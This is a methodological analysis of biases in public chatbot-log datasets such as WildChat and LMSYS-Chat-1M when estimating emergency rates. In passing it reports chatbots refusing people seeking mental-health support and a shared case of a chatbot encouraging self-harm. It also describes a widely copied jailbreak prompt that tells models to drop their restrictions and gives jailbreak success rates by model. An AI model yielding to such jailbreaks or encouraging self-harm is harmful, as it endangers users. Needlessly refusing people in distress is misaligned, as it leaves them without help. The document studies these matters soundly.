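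The Australian figures for intent also suggest that emergency messages are underrepresented in WildChat, since most of them probably ask for information or advice or express something. In WildChat, 13.9% of the conversations asked for information or advice, compared with 42.1% for ChatGPT, and 11.3% expressed something, compared with 18.1%. Self-expression as a *topic* was more common in WildChat, at 16.7% against 7.5%, but that category includes chitchat, games and role-play as well as personal reflection. It also rose from under 10% of conversations for most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025, when the site was receiving heavy automated traffic. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in chatbots. Software posing as a chat companion seems at least as likely an explanation, so the rise is not reliable evidence of more distress or more psychiatric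 emergencies.

The mix of countries matters because people in different places use chatbots differently, though the evidence on these differences is inconsistent. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) examined tweets about AI tools up to May 2023 and found that Chinese speakers mostly used chatbots in place of a search engine. That seems hard to reconcile with a work share of 83.8% in WildChat. But China blocks Twitter, so the Chinese speakers who post there are an unusual group too.

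### Heavy users, scripts and shared addresses

LMSYS-Chat-1M averaged 4.8 conversations per IP address, close to the original WildChat release's 5.1. These averages don't reflect the typical visitor, at least in WildChat, because a few people wrote an enormous amount. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who generated fiction in English produced more than 80% of it. They estimate that 10,082 people generated English fiction, so about 200 people produced at least 156,000 conversations, or 27% of all English conversations in the original release. When the team kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share dropped from 34% to 7.1%.

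A few heavy users can noticeably change the emergency rate. If the English conversations contained 5 emergencies per 10,000, and none came from the 200 heaviest fiction writers, removing those writers would raise the rate to 6.9 per 10,000.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that nearly 95% of users in the later WildChat release had a single conversation and about 99% had fewer than ten. Only 837 had at least 100 conversations and were active for at least 90 days. Yet Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's mix of topics is closer to that of Bing Copilot's heaviest users than to that of its lightest. One possible explanation is that many apparent one-time users were heavy users whose IP addresses kept changing.

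An IP address identifies an internet connection, not a person. A family's phones and laptops usually share one, and so can thousands of strangers who use the same mobile carrier or VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location. Providers also reassign addresses, and a phone gets a new one when it switches from home Wi-Fi to mobile data, so one person can have several. Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for this by merging addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 people, 22% fewer. The method works for someone who keeps revising one story, but it would probably count a person twice if they asked about a rash from home and about an overdose from a hospital waiting room.

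The country inferred from an IP address can also be wrong. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the Australian conversations studied by Ma and colleagues, far more than Persian speakers' share of Australia's population. Some of these users may have been in Iran, connecting through a VPN server in Australia. Some apparently American users could likewise have been in places without ChatGPT, in which case the real share from such places would be higher than 30%.

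Scripts also distort the counts. Zheng and colleagues noticed repeated templates in two of their 20 clusters. In the filtered version of the later WildChat release, Hicke and Tomlinson identified 774 templates that each open at least 100 conversations and together account for 39% of the data. If none of these conversations were emergencies, removing them would raise a rate of 5 per 10,000 to 8.2. The September 2024 cutoff avoids the bursts of nine of the ten most common templates. The exception, which asks for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, opens 145,547 conversations.

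Some repeated prompts come from many people rather than a script. The one that Zhao and colleagues call "Narotica", which instructs the model to drop its restrictions and write sexual stories, appears 3,903 times in WildChat from 211 users, or about 18 times each. They conclude that people copied it from the internet. It makes up less than 0.4% of the roughly one million conversations, so it has little effect on the total. But if 5 in every 10,000 conversations were emergencies, the whole first release would contain about 520, and a classifier that mistook this one prompt for an emergency would add more than seven times as many false ones.

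### Which way each group pushes the rates

In the table below, "down" means a group probably makes the rate per conversation lower than ChatGPT's, and "up" means it probably makes the rate higher. All the directions are inferences.

| Group | What is measured | Medical | Psychiatric | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, researchers and hobbyists | Topics, but not occupation | Down | Down | Down |
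| People using WildChat for work or study | 51% of US and 84% of Chinese conversations | Down | Down | Down |
| Young people | Homework is 18% of WildChat queries; age is unknown | Down | Up | Little effect |
| Heavy fiction writers | About 200 people wrote 27% of English WildChat | Down | Down | Down |
| Scripts | 39% of the filtered later WildChat | Down | Down | Down |
| People in places without ChatGPT | At least 30% of WildChat by address | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on local hazards |
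| People who lack other help | Nothing | Up | Up | Up |

Developers and fiction writers have emergencies too, but they lower the rate of emergencies in the two datasets because they add so many conversations about other things and many of them could take a personal problem to another chatbot.

Young people have fewer heart attacks and strokes than older people but report suicidal thoughts more often, so a young user base should have relatively more psychiatric emergencies and fewer medical ones. Since ChatGPT's users are young too, age probably affects the comparison only modestly.

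Exposure to disasters depends more on where people live than on their occupation. No country in South or Southeast Asia is among WildChat's nine largest sources, even though floods and cyclones there affect huge numbers of people. WildChat therefore likely underrepresents those disasters relative to a service with many users in the region. For hurricanes in the United States, the main problem is that WildChat has too few users. If its IP addresses were distributed across countries in the same proportions as its data, about 44,000 would be American, and few of those would be in the path of any one storm.

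The strongest reason to expect *more* emergencies is that a free chatbot with no account may attract people who have nowhere else to turn. They might be unable to afford a doctor, afraid that a family member will see their ChatGPT history, or living where ChatGPT is unavailable. Having no account may also change what the same people are willing to write. Nobody has measured how many people with nowhere else to turn used either site, but a small number could offset a lower rate among other users. Suppose that ChatGPT's rate is 5 emergencies per 10,000 users and that most WildChat users have half that rate. If 2% of WildChat's users came because they had no other help, and 1 in 100 of them described an emergency, the overall rate would be about 4.5 per 10,000, close to ChatGPT's. If 5% came for that reason, the rate would be about 7.4.

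This argument has limits, because ChatGPT was also free in most countries, though it required an account, and a person in trouble had to know that WildChat existed. Someone whose father has just collapsed is unlikely to look for a research project on Hugging Face, but a person who has felt suicidal for weeks has time to come across a link on Reddit and may have reasons to prefer a site that doesn't ask for a name. Free access is more likely to raise the rate of psychiatric emergencies than the rate of medical emergencies or disasters. This effect is also more likely in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which mostly attracted people who wanted to compare models.

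## How consent and anonymity change what people write

People could use the websites behind WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M without giving a name, but they first had to agree that strangers might read what they wrote. If this notice makes people in trouble leave or withhold personal details, the datasets contain too few emergencies. They may contain too many if anonymity leads people to write things they would never type into their own accounts.

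### The two notices

After the consent form, WildChat showed a pop-up with a short sentence about publication, so even users who hadn't read the form had to click past the pop-up before typing.

Zheng and colleagues relied on the LMSYS site's terms of use for consent. People often accept terms without reading them, so many visitors probably didn't realize their conversations might become public. If a notice scares people off, WildChat's notice probably scared off more people than the LMSYS terms did.

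Both sites asked users for consent before the conversation, and that consent covered everything in it. Agreeing is easy for someone who has come to fix a spreadsheet formula. If the same person returned two months later in despair, they couldn't choose to publish only the spreadsheet conversation.

### People who leave

Neither team reports how many visitors saw the notice and left. Medical researchers know more about this problem, because they often need patients' permission to use their records and can sometimes compare those who agree with those who don't. Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 such comparisons in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*. The two groups often differed in age, sex, income or health, but the differences had no consistent direction or size, so there is no standard correction for chatbot data.

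*Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison and colleagues, 2004) reports that about 7% of the patients who joined a stroke registry died in the hospital, compared with about 22% of those who did not join. This was partly because some patients died or went home before a nurse could ask them. The registry missed many of the worst strokes because getting consent took too long, whatever the patients thought about privacy.

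Clicking a consent button is much faster than talking to a nurse, so asking for consent should exclude fewer people at a chatbot website. Sudden emergencies are probably still undercounted, because someone whose father has started slurring his words won't stop to read a consent form. People in a longer crisis have time to read the form, but they also have more reason to object to it.

The stroke researchers could measure the bias in their sample because the hospitals had also treated the patients missing from it. People who quit WildChat at the consent form left no conversation, so nobody can check how many of them had an emergency.

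### People who stay

People who know that researchers are watching may behave differently, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of conversations that people shared by link, raises this objection to datasets such as WildChat. It doesn't measure the effect, and nobody knows what WildChat's users would have written in private. But researchers can look at what those users wrote despite the notice.

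*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of this. It randomly sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, at most one per IP address. It excluded conversations that opened with the same 20 characters as another, and those in which the user wrote fewer than 20 characters in total. GPT-4 then labeled any sensitive topics in each conversation.

| Topic | Share of the 5,000 conversations |
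|---|---|
| Academic and education | 29.9% |
| Quoted code | 19.5% |
| Fandom | 14.0% |
| Hobbies and habits | 8.7% |
| Financial and corporate | 7.2% |
| Sexual and erotic | 6.3% |
| Job, visa and other applications | 4.2% |
| Healthcare | 4.1% |
| Personal relationships | 3.3% |
| Emotions and mental health | 2.0% |
| Politics and religion | 0.7% |

To check the labels, the team read 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each topic. They dropped a twelfth topic, copied emails and messages, because fewer than 70% of its labels were right. Accuracy for the others averaged 87%. This check finds wrong labels but not missing ones, so if GPT-4 failed to label half of the conversations about mental health as such, the true share would be closer to 4%.

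Limiting the sample to one conversation per address also changed which task was most common, from writing stories in a smaller sample without the limit to requesting explanations. The percentages therefore describe the typical address better than the typical conversation. The healthcare figure is close to the 4.7% that Hicke and Tomlinson found among WildChat's least active users.

A commercial detection tool also flagged personal information in more than 70% of the sample, even though the WildChat team had already run its own software to remove it. Most of what the tool flagged was names of people and organizations, many of them probably fictional, and it sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. But some of the information was real, including a passport number, an API token and a person's description of their parents' divorce.

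Some people wrote about private matters despite the notice, but we can't tell how many others it deterred, because the study has no comparison group of similar people who saw no notice. If 2.0% of users wrote about their feelings in WildChat, the figure without a notice might have been 2.1% or 6%. Mireshghallah and colleagues also point out that nobody can tell whether users thought they were addressing the chat tool, the model, OpenAI or the researchers, and users who had forgotten about the researchers had no reason to hold back.

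Neither health figure measures how often emergencies occur. In the instructions to GPT-4, the mental health category covered "personal expressions" about emotions and mental health, but the healthcare category covered any "medical and healthcare information", so a nursing student's homework could count as healthcare. The example given for healthcare is a question about the minimum age for taking steroids in Estonia. The 2.0% for mental health amounts to 100 conversations. If one in 50 of those were an emergency, the sample would contain two emergencies (4 in 10,000 conversations), which is far too few to estimate a rate.

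The study's detection tool also found a person's name in 68% of the conversations about emotions and mental health, but in only 28% of those about healthcare. This makes sense, since people explain their distress by talking about a husband or a boss, while a question about a rash needs no names. If the filter for personal information in LMSYS-Chat-1M reacted to names, it probably removed a larger share of psychiatric emergencies than of medical ones.

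People may also hold back less as a conversation goes on. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. In the longer conversations, 60% of the private disclosures came in the last quarter. The team suggests that people gradually stop thinking about privacy. Another explanation is that they give personal details only when the chatbot needs them. Either way, a search of first messages alone will miss some people who took a while to say what was wrong.

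### Writing without an account

Anonymity can greatly affect what people admit. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) tested this with US soldiers who had returned from Iraq. The soldiers filled in the army's routine health questionnaire under their own names, and many then answered an anonymous survey. They reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey.

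Anonymity probably has a smaller effect on a chatbot website. The soldiers had good reason to fear for their careers if the army read their answers, while a ChatGPT account may be tied only to an email address. The anonymous survey also didn't warn soldiers that it might publish their exact words, and ticking a box about suicidal thoughts is easier than describing them. Still, having no account may matter a great deal to people who fear that their family will see their chat history.

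OpenAI's moderation service, Detoxify or both flagged 10.46% of user turns in WildChat. Researchers often take this high rate as evidence that anonymity made people write more freely. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a site without registration attracts people who want to write things they would avoid on a site where they could be identified. Mollaeefar and colleagues also attribute the large amount of toxic conversation in WildChat to anonymous use.

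By itself, OpenAI's moderation service flags 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, according to figures that Yan and colleagues quote. Anonymity can't fully explain this twofold difference, because the LMSYS site didn't require an account either. Other possible causes include the audience, the models or a few people who sent hundreds of erotic prompts. WildChat's more prominent notice would, if anything, have lowered its rate.

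Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people may have used WildChat to hide activities that OpenAI forbids, since OpenAI can ban them from its own service. They expect this to have inflated the share of erotic stories and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They call this bias an unavoidable limitation, given how little other data is public.

Fear of a ban hardly affects messages about emergencies, since people don't expect to be banned for asking about chest pain. Some may worry that a message about suicide will get their account flagged, and others may not want to ask about a bad reaction to an illegal drug while logged in. But in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 33,968 of the 54,427 flagged conversations (62%) were flagged as sexual, and self-harm was the rarest category. Someone who writes erotica on an anonymous site may still be reluctant to write about wanting to die, particularly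 if the site has just said that it may publish the conversation. So although WildChat has twice the flagged content of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it may not have twice the psychiatric emergencies.

### Conversations that people chose to share

Another way to collect conversations is to gather those that people published themselves. People see no consent notice before the chat, and they can write freely because they don't yet know that they will share anything. The selection happens afterward, when they decide whether others should see the finished conversation.

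ShareGPT is an early collection of about 94,000 conversations that ChatGPT users posted. Mireshghallah and colleagues compared 1,000 of them with WildChat and found that ShareGPT consisted mostly of explanations, factual questions and code, all of which were much more common than in WildChat. They think this is because of what people choose to share. The amount of detectable personal information was similar in the two datasets. They report the rates of sensitive topics only for WildChat, so the comparison can't show whether people who share conversations afterward leave out more of those about health or distress.

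ShareChat is larger, with 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, dated April 2023 to October 2025. Yan and colleagues found them by searching the Internet Archive for addresses in the format each company uses for shared links. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user turns, less than half WildChat's rate. The team attributes this to self-selection, since people tend to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable.

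The ranking, however, depends on whether flags are counted by turn or by conversation. OpenAI's moderation service flagged a slightly smaller share of turns in ShareChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but it flagged at least one message in 9.4% of ShareChat's conversations, compared with 5.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's. ShareChat's conversations are more than twice as long on average, so each has more chances to trigger a flag. OpenAI has also updated the service since 2023, so any comparison across these years is rough.

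*sharetrawl* extends ShareChat to nine services and also looks for links on Reddit, Bluesky, GitHub and other sites. Almost a third of its links came from ShareChat's list, so the two collections are not independent. An AI model labeled 783 conversations as involving self-harm, or about 32 in every 10,000. The label is for harmful content in general and could include fiction or a journalist's test of a chatbot, so this figure can't be read as a rate of psychiatric emergencies. The project's page warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous", so a conversation in which a chatbot encourages someone to hurt themselves may spread widely, while one in which it gives a hotline number probably stays private.

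The mix of services affects the overall rate too. The same model flagged 10.37% of conversations with Grok as harmful, compared with 4.13% for ChatGPT and 2.28% for Perplexity. Conversations with Grok made up about a tenth of ShareChat but a third of *sharetrawl*. If Grok's share grew again next year, the overall rate would probably rise even without any change in how people used each service.

Some people who shared a conversation didn't mean to publish it. Mollaeefar and colleagues note that companies introduced shared links with little guidance about privacy, and that users had limited awareness of the risk. Search engines then listed many of the links until a public outcry led companies to get them removed from the results. A woman who sent her sister a link to a conversation about a panic attack may have thought only her sister would read it. Shared collections probably contain some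 crises for this reason, but only from people who had someone to send a link to.

Of 100,342 shared conversations, 8,131 (8%) contained risky private information. About 3% of those involved health, or roughly 240 conversations (24 in every 10,000). Healthcare was 17 times as common in the WildChat sample, at 410 in 10,000. Most of this gap must come from the definitions, because a general question about steroids counts as healthcare but discloses nothing risky about the person asking. Using the gap to estimate how much people hold back when sharing would therefore give far too high a figure.

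Yan and colleagues suggest using datasets collected with users' consent together with datasets of conversations that users chose to post, since being watched distorts the first kind and self-selection distorts the second. This is a sensible way to find different kinds of conversation, but the true rate lies between the two estimates only if one is too high and the other is too low. For medical emergencies, both may well be too low, because a person with chest pain is unlikely to stop for a consent form or to post the conversation afterward.

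### Which way the bias goes

The table gives the most likely direction of the bias for each type of emergency, compared with a private chatbot that requires an account. These directions are judgments, since nobody has measured them for chatbots.

| Emergency | People leave | People hold back | No account needed | Net effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden illness or injury | Down, for lack of time | Little effect | Little effect | Probably somewhat down |
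| Reaction to an illegal drug, or another stigmatized medical emergency | Down | Down | Up | Unknown |
| Suicidal crisis or self-harm | Down | Down | Up, perhaps strongly | Unknown |
| Flood, fire or storm | Down, for lack of time | Little effect, though people may omit their address | Little effect | Probably slightly down |

A rough calculation shows why even the direction of the bias is unknown for suicidal crises. Suppose 60% of people in such a crisis continue past the notice, compared with 90% of everyone else. The selection ratio is then 0.67. If a third of those who stay don't mention the crisis, the ratio falls to 0.44. If anonymity doubles the number willing to mention it, as at the low end of the soldiers' results, the ratio rises to 0.89, and the dataset slightly understates the true rate. If it quadruples the number, the ratio is 1.78, and the dataset overstates the true rate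 by more than three-quarters.

Comparing WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M can't show how consent or anonymity changes what people write, because both sites asked for consent to publication and neither required an account. A company could roughly estimate the effect of anonymity by comparing people who log in to its chatbot with people who don't, although the two groups may differ in other ways. That comparison wouldn't measure the effect of telling people that their conversations may be published.

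An experiment could separate the effects of consent and anonymity. A chatbot website would randomly assign each new visitor to see either a publication notice or a promise of privacy, and to use the site with or without an account. Researchers would count emergencies in all four groups but publish conversations only from people who had agreed. They would also record how many people left at each screen, which neither WildChat nor LMSYS-Chat-1M reports.

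Detecting an effect on emergencies would take a very large experiment. If 5 in 10,000 visitors had an emergency and the notice cut this to 2.5, the experiment would need about 190,000 visitors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, nearly as many as the number of IP addresses in the original WildChat release. A much smaller one would be enough if it counted all personal conversations about mental health. If the notice cut these from 2% of visitors to 1%, the experiment would need fewer than 5,000 visitors. This would replace a guess about the notice's effect with a measurement, but the result would apply to emergencies only if people in acute danger react to a notice in the same way as people who are merely unhappy.

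## How the models and the interface on offer shape the conversations

A person in trouble will probably turn to an assistant they already use and trust, but few people used the websites behind WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M as a regular, trusted assistant. The models on offer influenced who visited and what they typed. The sites also lacked features that make people more likely to discuss personal problems with a chatbot.

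### Which models people talked to

LMSYS-Chat-1M covers 25 models, but almost half of its million conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, an open model from the site's own team. Zheng and colleagues explain that this is largely because Vicuna was the default. GPT-4 accounts for 7,304 conversations and GPT-3.5 for 7,578, so the models closest to ChatGPT make up only 1.5% of the dataset.

WildChat originally had separate pages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 page received about three-quarters of the conversations, but Zhao and colleagues counted more conversations with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5 from January 2024 onward.

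### Choosing a model for its lax safeguards

Some visitors to the LMSYS site may have picked a model because it would answer requests that others refused. When Zheng and colleagues tried 50 jailbreak conversations on several models, Vicuna-13B gave a harmful reply 66% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-4 and 16% for Llama-2-13B-chat, a Meta model with safety training.

Users wrote at least one flagged message in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, but only 3% of those with Vicuna-13B. Both models come from the same family, which had no safety training, so the gap probably comes from the users. A few people writing erotica could account for much of it, since 6,279 of the 6,721 Vicuna-33B conversations with flagged replies included sexual replies.

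Erotic conversations lower the emergency rate, but models with few restrictions might also attract people in crisis whom another chatbot has turned away, which would raise it. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, and 13 said that a chatbot had refused them. The sample is too small to show how common such refusals are, and nobody knows whether people who were refused sought out Vicuna.

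### Refusals and poor answers

A refusal lowers the count of emergencies only if it comes before the person has described the danger. The message "I've just taken all my pills" counts as an emergency whatever the chatbot replies. But someone who first asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, gets a refusal and leaves may never mention having taken any.

Kireyev estimated how often refusals make people leave. The same model sometimes refuses a message and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so the study could compare how often users wrote again in each case. The data were precise enough to estimate this for 13 combinations of model and conversation pool. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

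Even the largest of these effects would change an emergency count very little. Suppose 500 people would have described an emergency, half of them only after the chatbot's first reply. If the model refused the first request from 50 of those 250, and each refusal cut the chance of another message by 17 percentage points, the dataset would lose eight or nine emergencies, less than 2% of the total.

Useless answers could keep more emergencies out of the datasets than refusals do, because a weak model can give a useless answer to any question. Kireyev's study doesn't measure this effect or show whether people who got a refusal came back another day.

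Kireyev found that every WildChat conversation with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model added in the later release, stops after the first reply. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* lists 61,396 of these conversations. They can contain only emergencies that users stated in their first message, so it is best to leave them out of any comparison that includes later messages.

### Short conversations

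Conversations average 2.0 turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.5 in the original WildChat release, where about 59% have only one turn. Private ChatGPT conversations seem to be much longer. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 regular ChatGPT users donated their histories, which averaged 6.0 turns per conversation. WildChat users who met the same activity requirements averaged 2.6.

Short conversations give people less room to work up to saying what is wrong, which matters most for personal subjects. In the Australian part of WildChat, Ma and colleagues found that conversations averaged 3.1 turns on health and self-care and 3.0 on relationships and personal reflection, but only 1.4 on translation.

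Conversation length also directly affects the rate per conversation. If 1 in 10,000 turns described an emergency on both services, and no conversation contained two such turns, the rate would be 6.0 per 10,000 conversations for the ChatGPT donors and 2.6 for the WildChat users. WildChat's rate would be less than half as high even though its users mentioned emergencies just as often per turn. The rate per turn avoids this problem.

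### Comparing two models side by side

Two of the three LMSYS interfaces showed answers from two models side by side. This layout suits riddles, coding problems and other questions that reveal which model is better, and it also encourages users to invent emergencies. It doesn't encourage long conversations, and an earlier release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations averaged 1.2 turns.

LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't record which interface a person used. Each row lists one model, so a message sent to two models may appear in two rows, and one emergency could be counted twice. Researchers should look for emergency conversations with identical user messages and check whether one person sent them to two models.

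### What the pages lacked

Neither site offered a phone app, voice, image uploads or memory of earlier chats. Microsoft's figures for Copilot, its consumer assistant, suggest that the lack of a phone app affects which conversations the datasets contain. *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, reports that among health conversations in January 2026, people on phones asked about symptoms and conditions at twice the rate of people on computers. Conversations about emotional wellbeing were 75% more common on phones.

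People could still open WildChat in a phone's browser, and the dataset includes browser details that usually reveal the type of device. If the emergency rate were 8 per 10,000 conversations on phones and 4 on computers, a site with 10% of its conversations on phones would have a rate of 4.4, and a service with 60% would have 6.4. Researchers can calculate WildChat's rate for each type of device and weight those rates by the mix of devices in the target population. This would not correct for the absence of people who would only use an app.

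Voice may also encourage people to confide in a chatbot. In the donated ChatGPT histories, users treated the chatbot as a companion in 35.2% of turns in audio conversations and 13.7% of other turns. People who want company may be more likely to choose voice, so voice may not cause the whole difference. Voice also makes a chatbot easier to use for someone who is driving or has hurt their hands. If people can't send images, they can't show the chatbot a rash or the label on a bottle of pills, and some will go elsewhere.

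ChatGPT's memory and saved chats let people continue earlier conversations. The donated conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from first message to last, compared with 0.4 hours for those of similarly active WildChat users. Someone who has been telling ChatGPT about panic attacks for months can write "it's happening again" without explaining what they mean, but on WildChat they would have to explain their history first.

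The WildChat page also let people send empty messages, and the model sometimes replied as if they had asked something. A classifier that reads the whole conversation might therefore find an emergency that the chatbot made up.

### Testing for these effects inside the data

Researchers can look for signs of these effects by comparing emergency rates within each dataset. WildChat allows far more comparisons.

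| Comparison | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Yes |
| Interface | One text page per model family in the original release | Not recorded |
| Month | Yes | No |
| Phone or computer | Usually, from browser details | No |
| Time of day | Yes, after converting to local time | No |

Comparisons between models should use only what users wrote. Zheng and colleagues list 158 Vicuna-13B conversations in which the moderation service flagged a reply for self-harm, but none for Llama-2-13B-chat. Users may still have written to Llama-2 about self-harm. Kireyev found that this model refused 68% of English first messages with even a slight moderation signal, which left few replies that the service would flag.

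Small counts also make estimates imprecise. If 5 in 10,000 conversations were emergencies, GPT-4's part of LMSYS-Chat-1M would contain about four. A count of four is consistent with any underlying rate from about 1.5 to 14 per 10,000. The original WildChat release averages about 80,000 conversations a month, which would include roughly 40 emergencies at the same rate, and chance alone could move the monthly count between about 28 and 52.

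GPT-4 was absent from WildChat from July to October 2023. If the overall emergency rate fell in July and rose again in November, people who came for GPT-4 may have brought more emergencies than other visitors. But OpenAI also updated its models on June 27, and Zhao and colleagues think this update is the main reason toxic replies fell sharply. Either event could therefore explain a change in July, so GPT-4's return in November allows a cleaner comparison.

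Even a large and reliable difference in emergency rates between two models may only reflect who chose them. In an invented example, people testing chatbots have an emergency in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and people seeking advice have one in 20 of every 10,000, whichever model they use.

| | Testers' conversations | Advice seekers' conversations | Emergencies | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
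| Default model | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 20 = 29 | 2.9 |
| Well-known model | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 + 100 = 105 | 10.5 |

Conversations with the well-known model have more than three times the emergency rate of those with the default, even though neither model affected what anyone wrote. If the site had assigned models at random, both rates would have been about 6.7.

Kireyev's results show the same problem in real data. With Koala-13B, another open model on the LMSYS site, users were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer. Among similar prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, because most of it came from what people had asked. The effect of a refusal also varied between groups of users talking to the same version of GPT-4o. It lowered the chance that they would write again by 7.6 points in a sample of general WildChat traffic and by 2.9 points in a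 sample chosen for riskier prompts.

Researchers can check whether a model's replies affect how often emergencies appear by counting those in first messages separately. People write first messages before the model has replied, so its replies in that conversation can't explain a difference between models there. If the difference appears only in later messages, the replies may have caused it, although users of the two models may also differ in how long they tend to stay.

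Chatbot Arena picked both models at random for its anonymous comparisons, which made them close to an experiment. But LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't mark these conversations, so outsiders can't separate them from those in which people chose a model themselves.

### How habits have changed since 2023

People whose conversations were collected in 2023 were early users of a new technology, and it has since become more common to take a health problem to a chatbot. The donated ChatGPT histories show this most directly because they follow the same people over several years. Health's share of conversations was 33% larger with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, than with GPT-3.5, and mental health's share was 19% larger. Programming's share fell by about half. The proportion of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

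These donors had all held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, so their data can't show how occasional users changed. In a much larger sample of 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025, *It's About Time*) also found a shift away from programming, which fell in the rankings while society, culture and history rose. They think existing users found new uses and less technical people joined. Health was the top topic on phones throughout, but the report gives only ranks, so health's share may have grown or shrunk.

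If emergencies grew as fast as the topics in the donated histories, a rate of 5 per 10,000, half medical and half psychiatric, would have risen to about 6.3. Conversation length could change the rate by more than that. But emergencies may have grown faster than the topics, since people could ask a chatbot about vitamins for years before they trust it with thoughts of suicide.

No single adjustment for the age of the data will suit every target population, because the topics people raise vary by country. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), health accounts for 5.4% of ChatGPT conversations in Pakistan and 11.6% in Brazil. Emotional wellbeing makes up 17.2% of health conversations in Brazil (about 2% of all conversations there) but 1.8% in Nigeria (about 0.1%).

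*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that mental health took up 3.1% of conversations on average for people who scored below 10 on a standard depression questionnaire, and 5.7% for those who scored 10 or more. In the two weeks before the survey, the figures were 3.2% and 6.7%. Even people with more symptoms used ChatGPT mostly for other things, which fits the idea that people take their distress to the assistant they already use.

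### What WildChat's later conversations can add

More than half of the conversations in the later WildChat release use GPT-4o. Visitors still used a public test page without an account, so researchers can check whether health questions became more common there too. A rise similar to the one in the donated histories would suggest that habits had changed outside ChatGPT's own app as well. If there was no rise, people might have taken their health questions elsewhere.

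WildChat's audience may have changed at the same time. In May 2024, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users limited access to GPT-4o, which removed one reason to visit WildChat. Automated traffic makes rates per user unreliable after August 2024, so for estimating those rates the later release adds only four months to the original, May to August 2024. The conversations after August can still provide examples of how people describe emergencies to newer models.

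Even the full version of the later release leaves out 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as sexual content involving minors. Most may be fiction, but some could be from children describing ongoing abuse, so the release may undercount these emergencies. It also has no conversations from the past 16 months and can't show what people now say by voice, with a photo or to an assistant that remembers them.

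## Finding and counting medical and psychiatric emergencies

Both datasets come with labels from OpenAI's moderation service, including one for self-harm. These flags are quick to count, so people are most likely to quote figures based on them. But a self-harm flag doesn't show that anyone was in danger, and the service has no flag for a heart attack or a stroke. A better count requires searching what people wrote. Because emergencies are rare, even a very accurate search will usually return more false alarms than emergencies.

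### What the self-harm flags count

Zheng and colleagues report that 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M (0.086%) have a self-harm flag. This count includes flags on the chatbot's replies. The paper gives separate counts for flagged replies for only seven of the 25 models, but these include 216 conversations with a self-harm flag, so the chatbot's replies were flagged in at least a quarter of the 863. The dataset stores the result for each message, so researchers can recount using only what users wrote.

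For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues give a self-harm figure of 0.05% in an appendix table that doesn't state the denominator. The table's figures fit a count of turns in which the service flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. They can't cover user messages alone, because the table lists 0.02% for violence in Dolly, a dataset in which the service flagged 0.00% of user messages. The table also lists 5.93% for sexual content in WildChat. That is too high for replies alone, since the service flagged only 5.18% of them for any reason, and too high for messages and replies pooled, which would give at most about 5.6%.

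If WildChat's 0.05% is a share of turns, about 1,300 of its 2.6 million turns have a self-harm flag. That would be about 13 flagged conversations per 10,000 if each turn came from a different conversation, or about 3 if they came four to a conversation. The LMSYS-Chat-1M rate is 8.6 per 10,000, so we can't tell from 0.05% and 0.086% which site had the higher rate of self-harm conversations. The rates per turn could be nearly equal, since the 863 flagged LMSYS conversations contain at least 863 flagged turns out of about two million, or 0.043%. Counting the flagged conversations in the full WildChat file would settle the question.

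Neither figure is an emergency rate, because the service classifies the content of a text, not the writer's situation. It can flag a scene from a novel, a role-play or an attempt to provoke a shocking reply from the model. It also misses many real crises. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* describes a test of a newer version of the service on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about mental health crises. The service caught 41.9% of the crisis messages, and fewer than 10% for some types of crisis. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright, so the service might do even worse with people who only hint at it. On 794 messages written by people, mostly about suicide and self-harm, it caught 88% of the crises but also flagged 10% of the other messages. Verily, which ran these tests, makes a competing filter.

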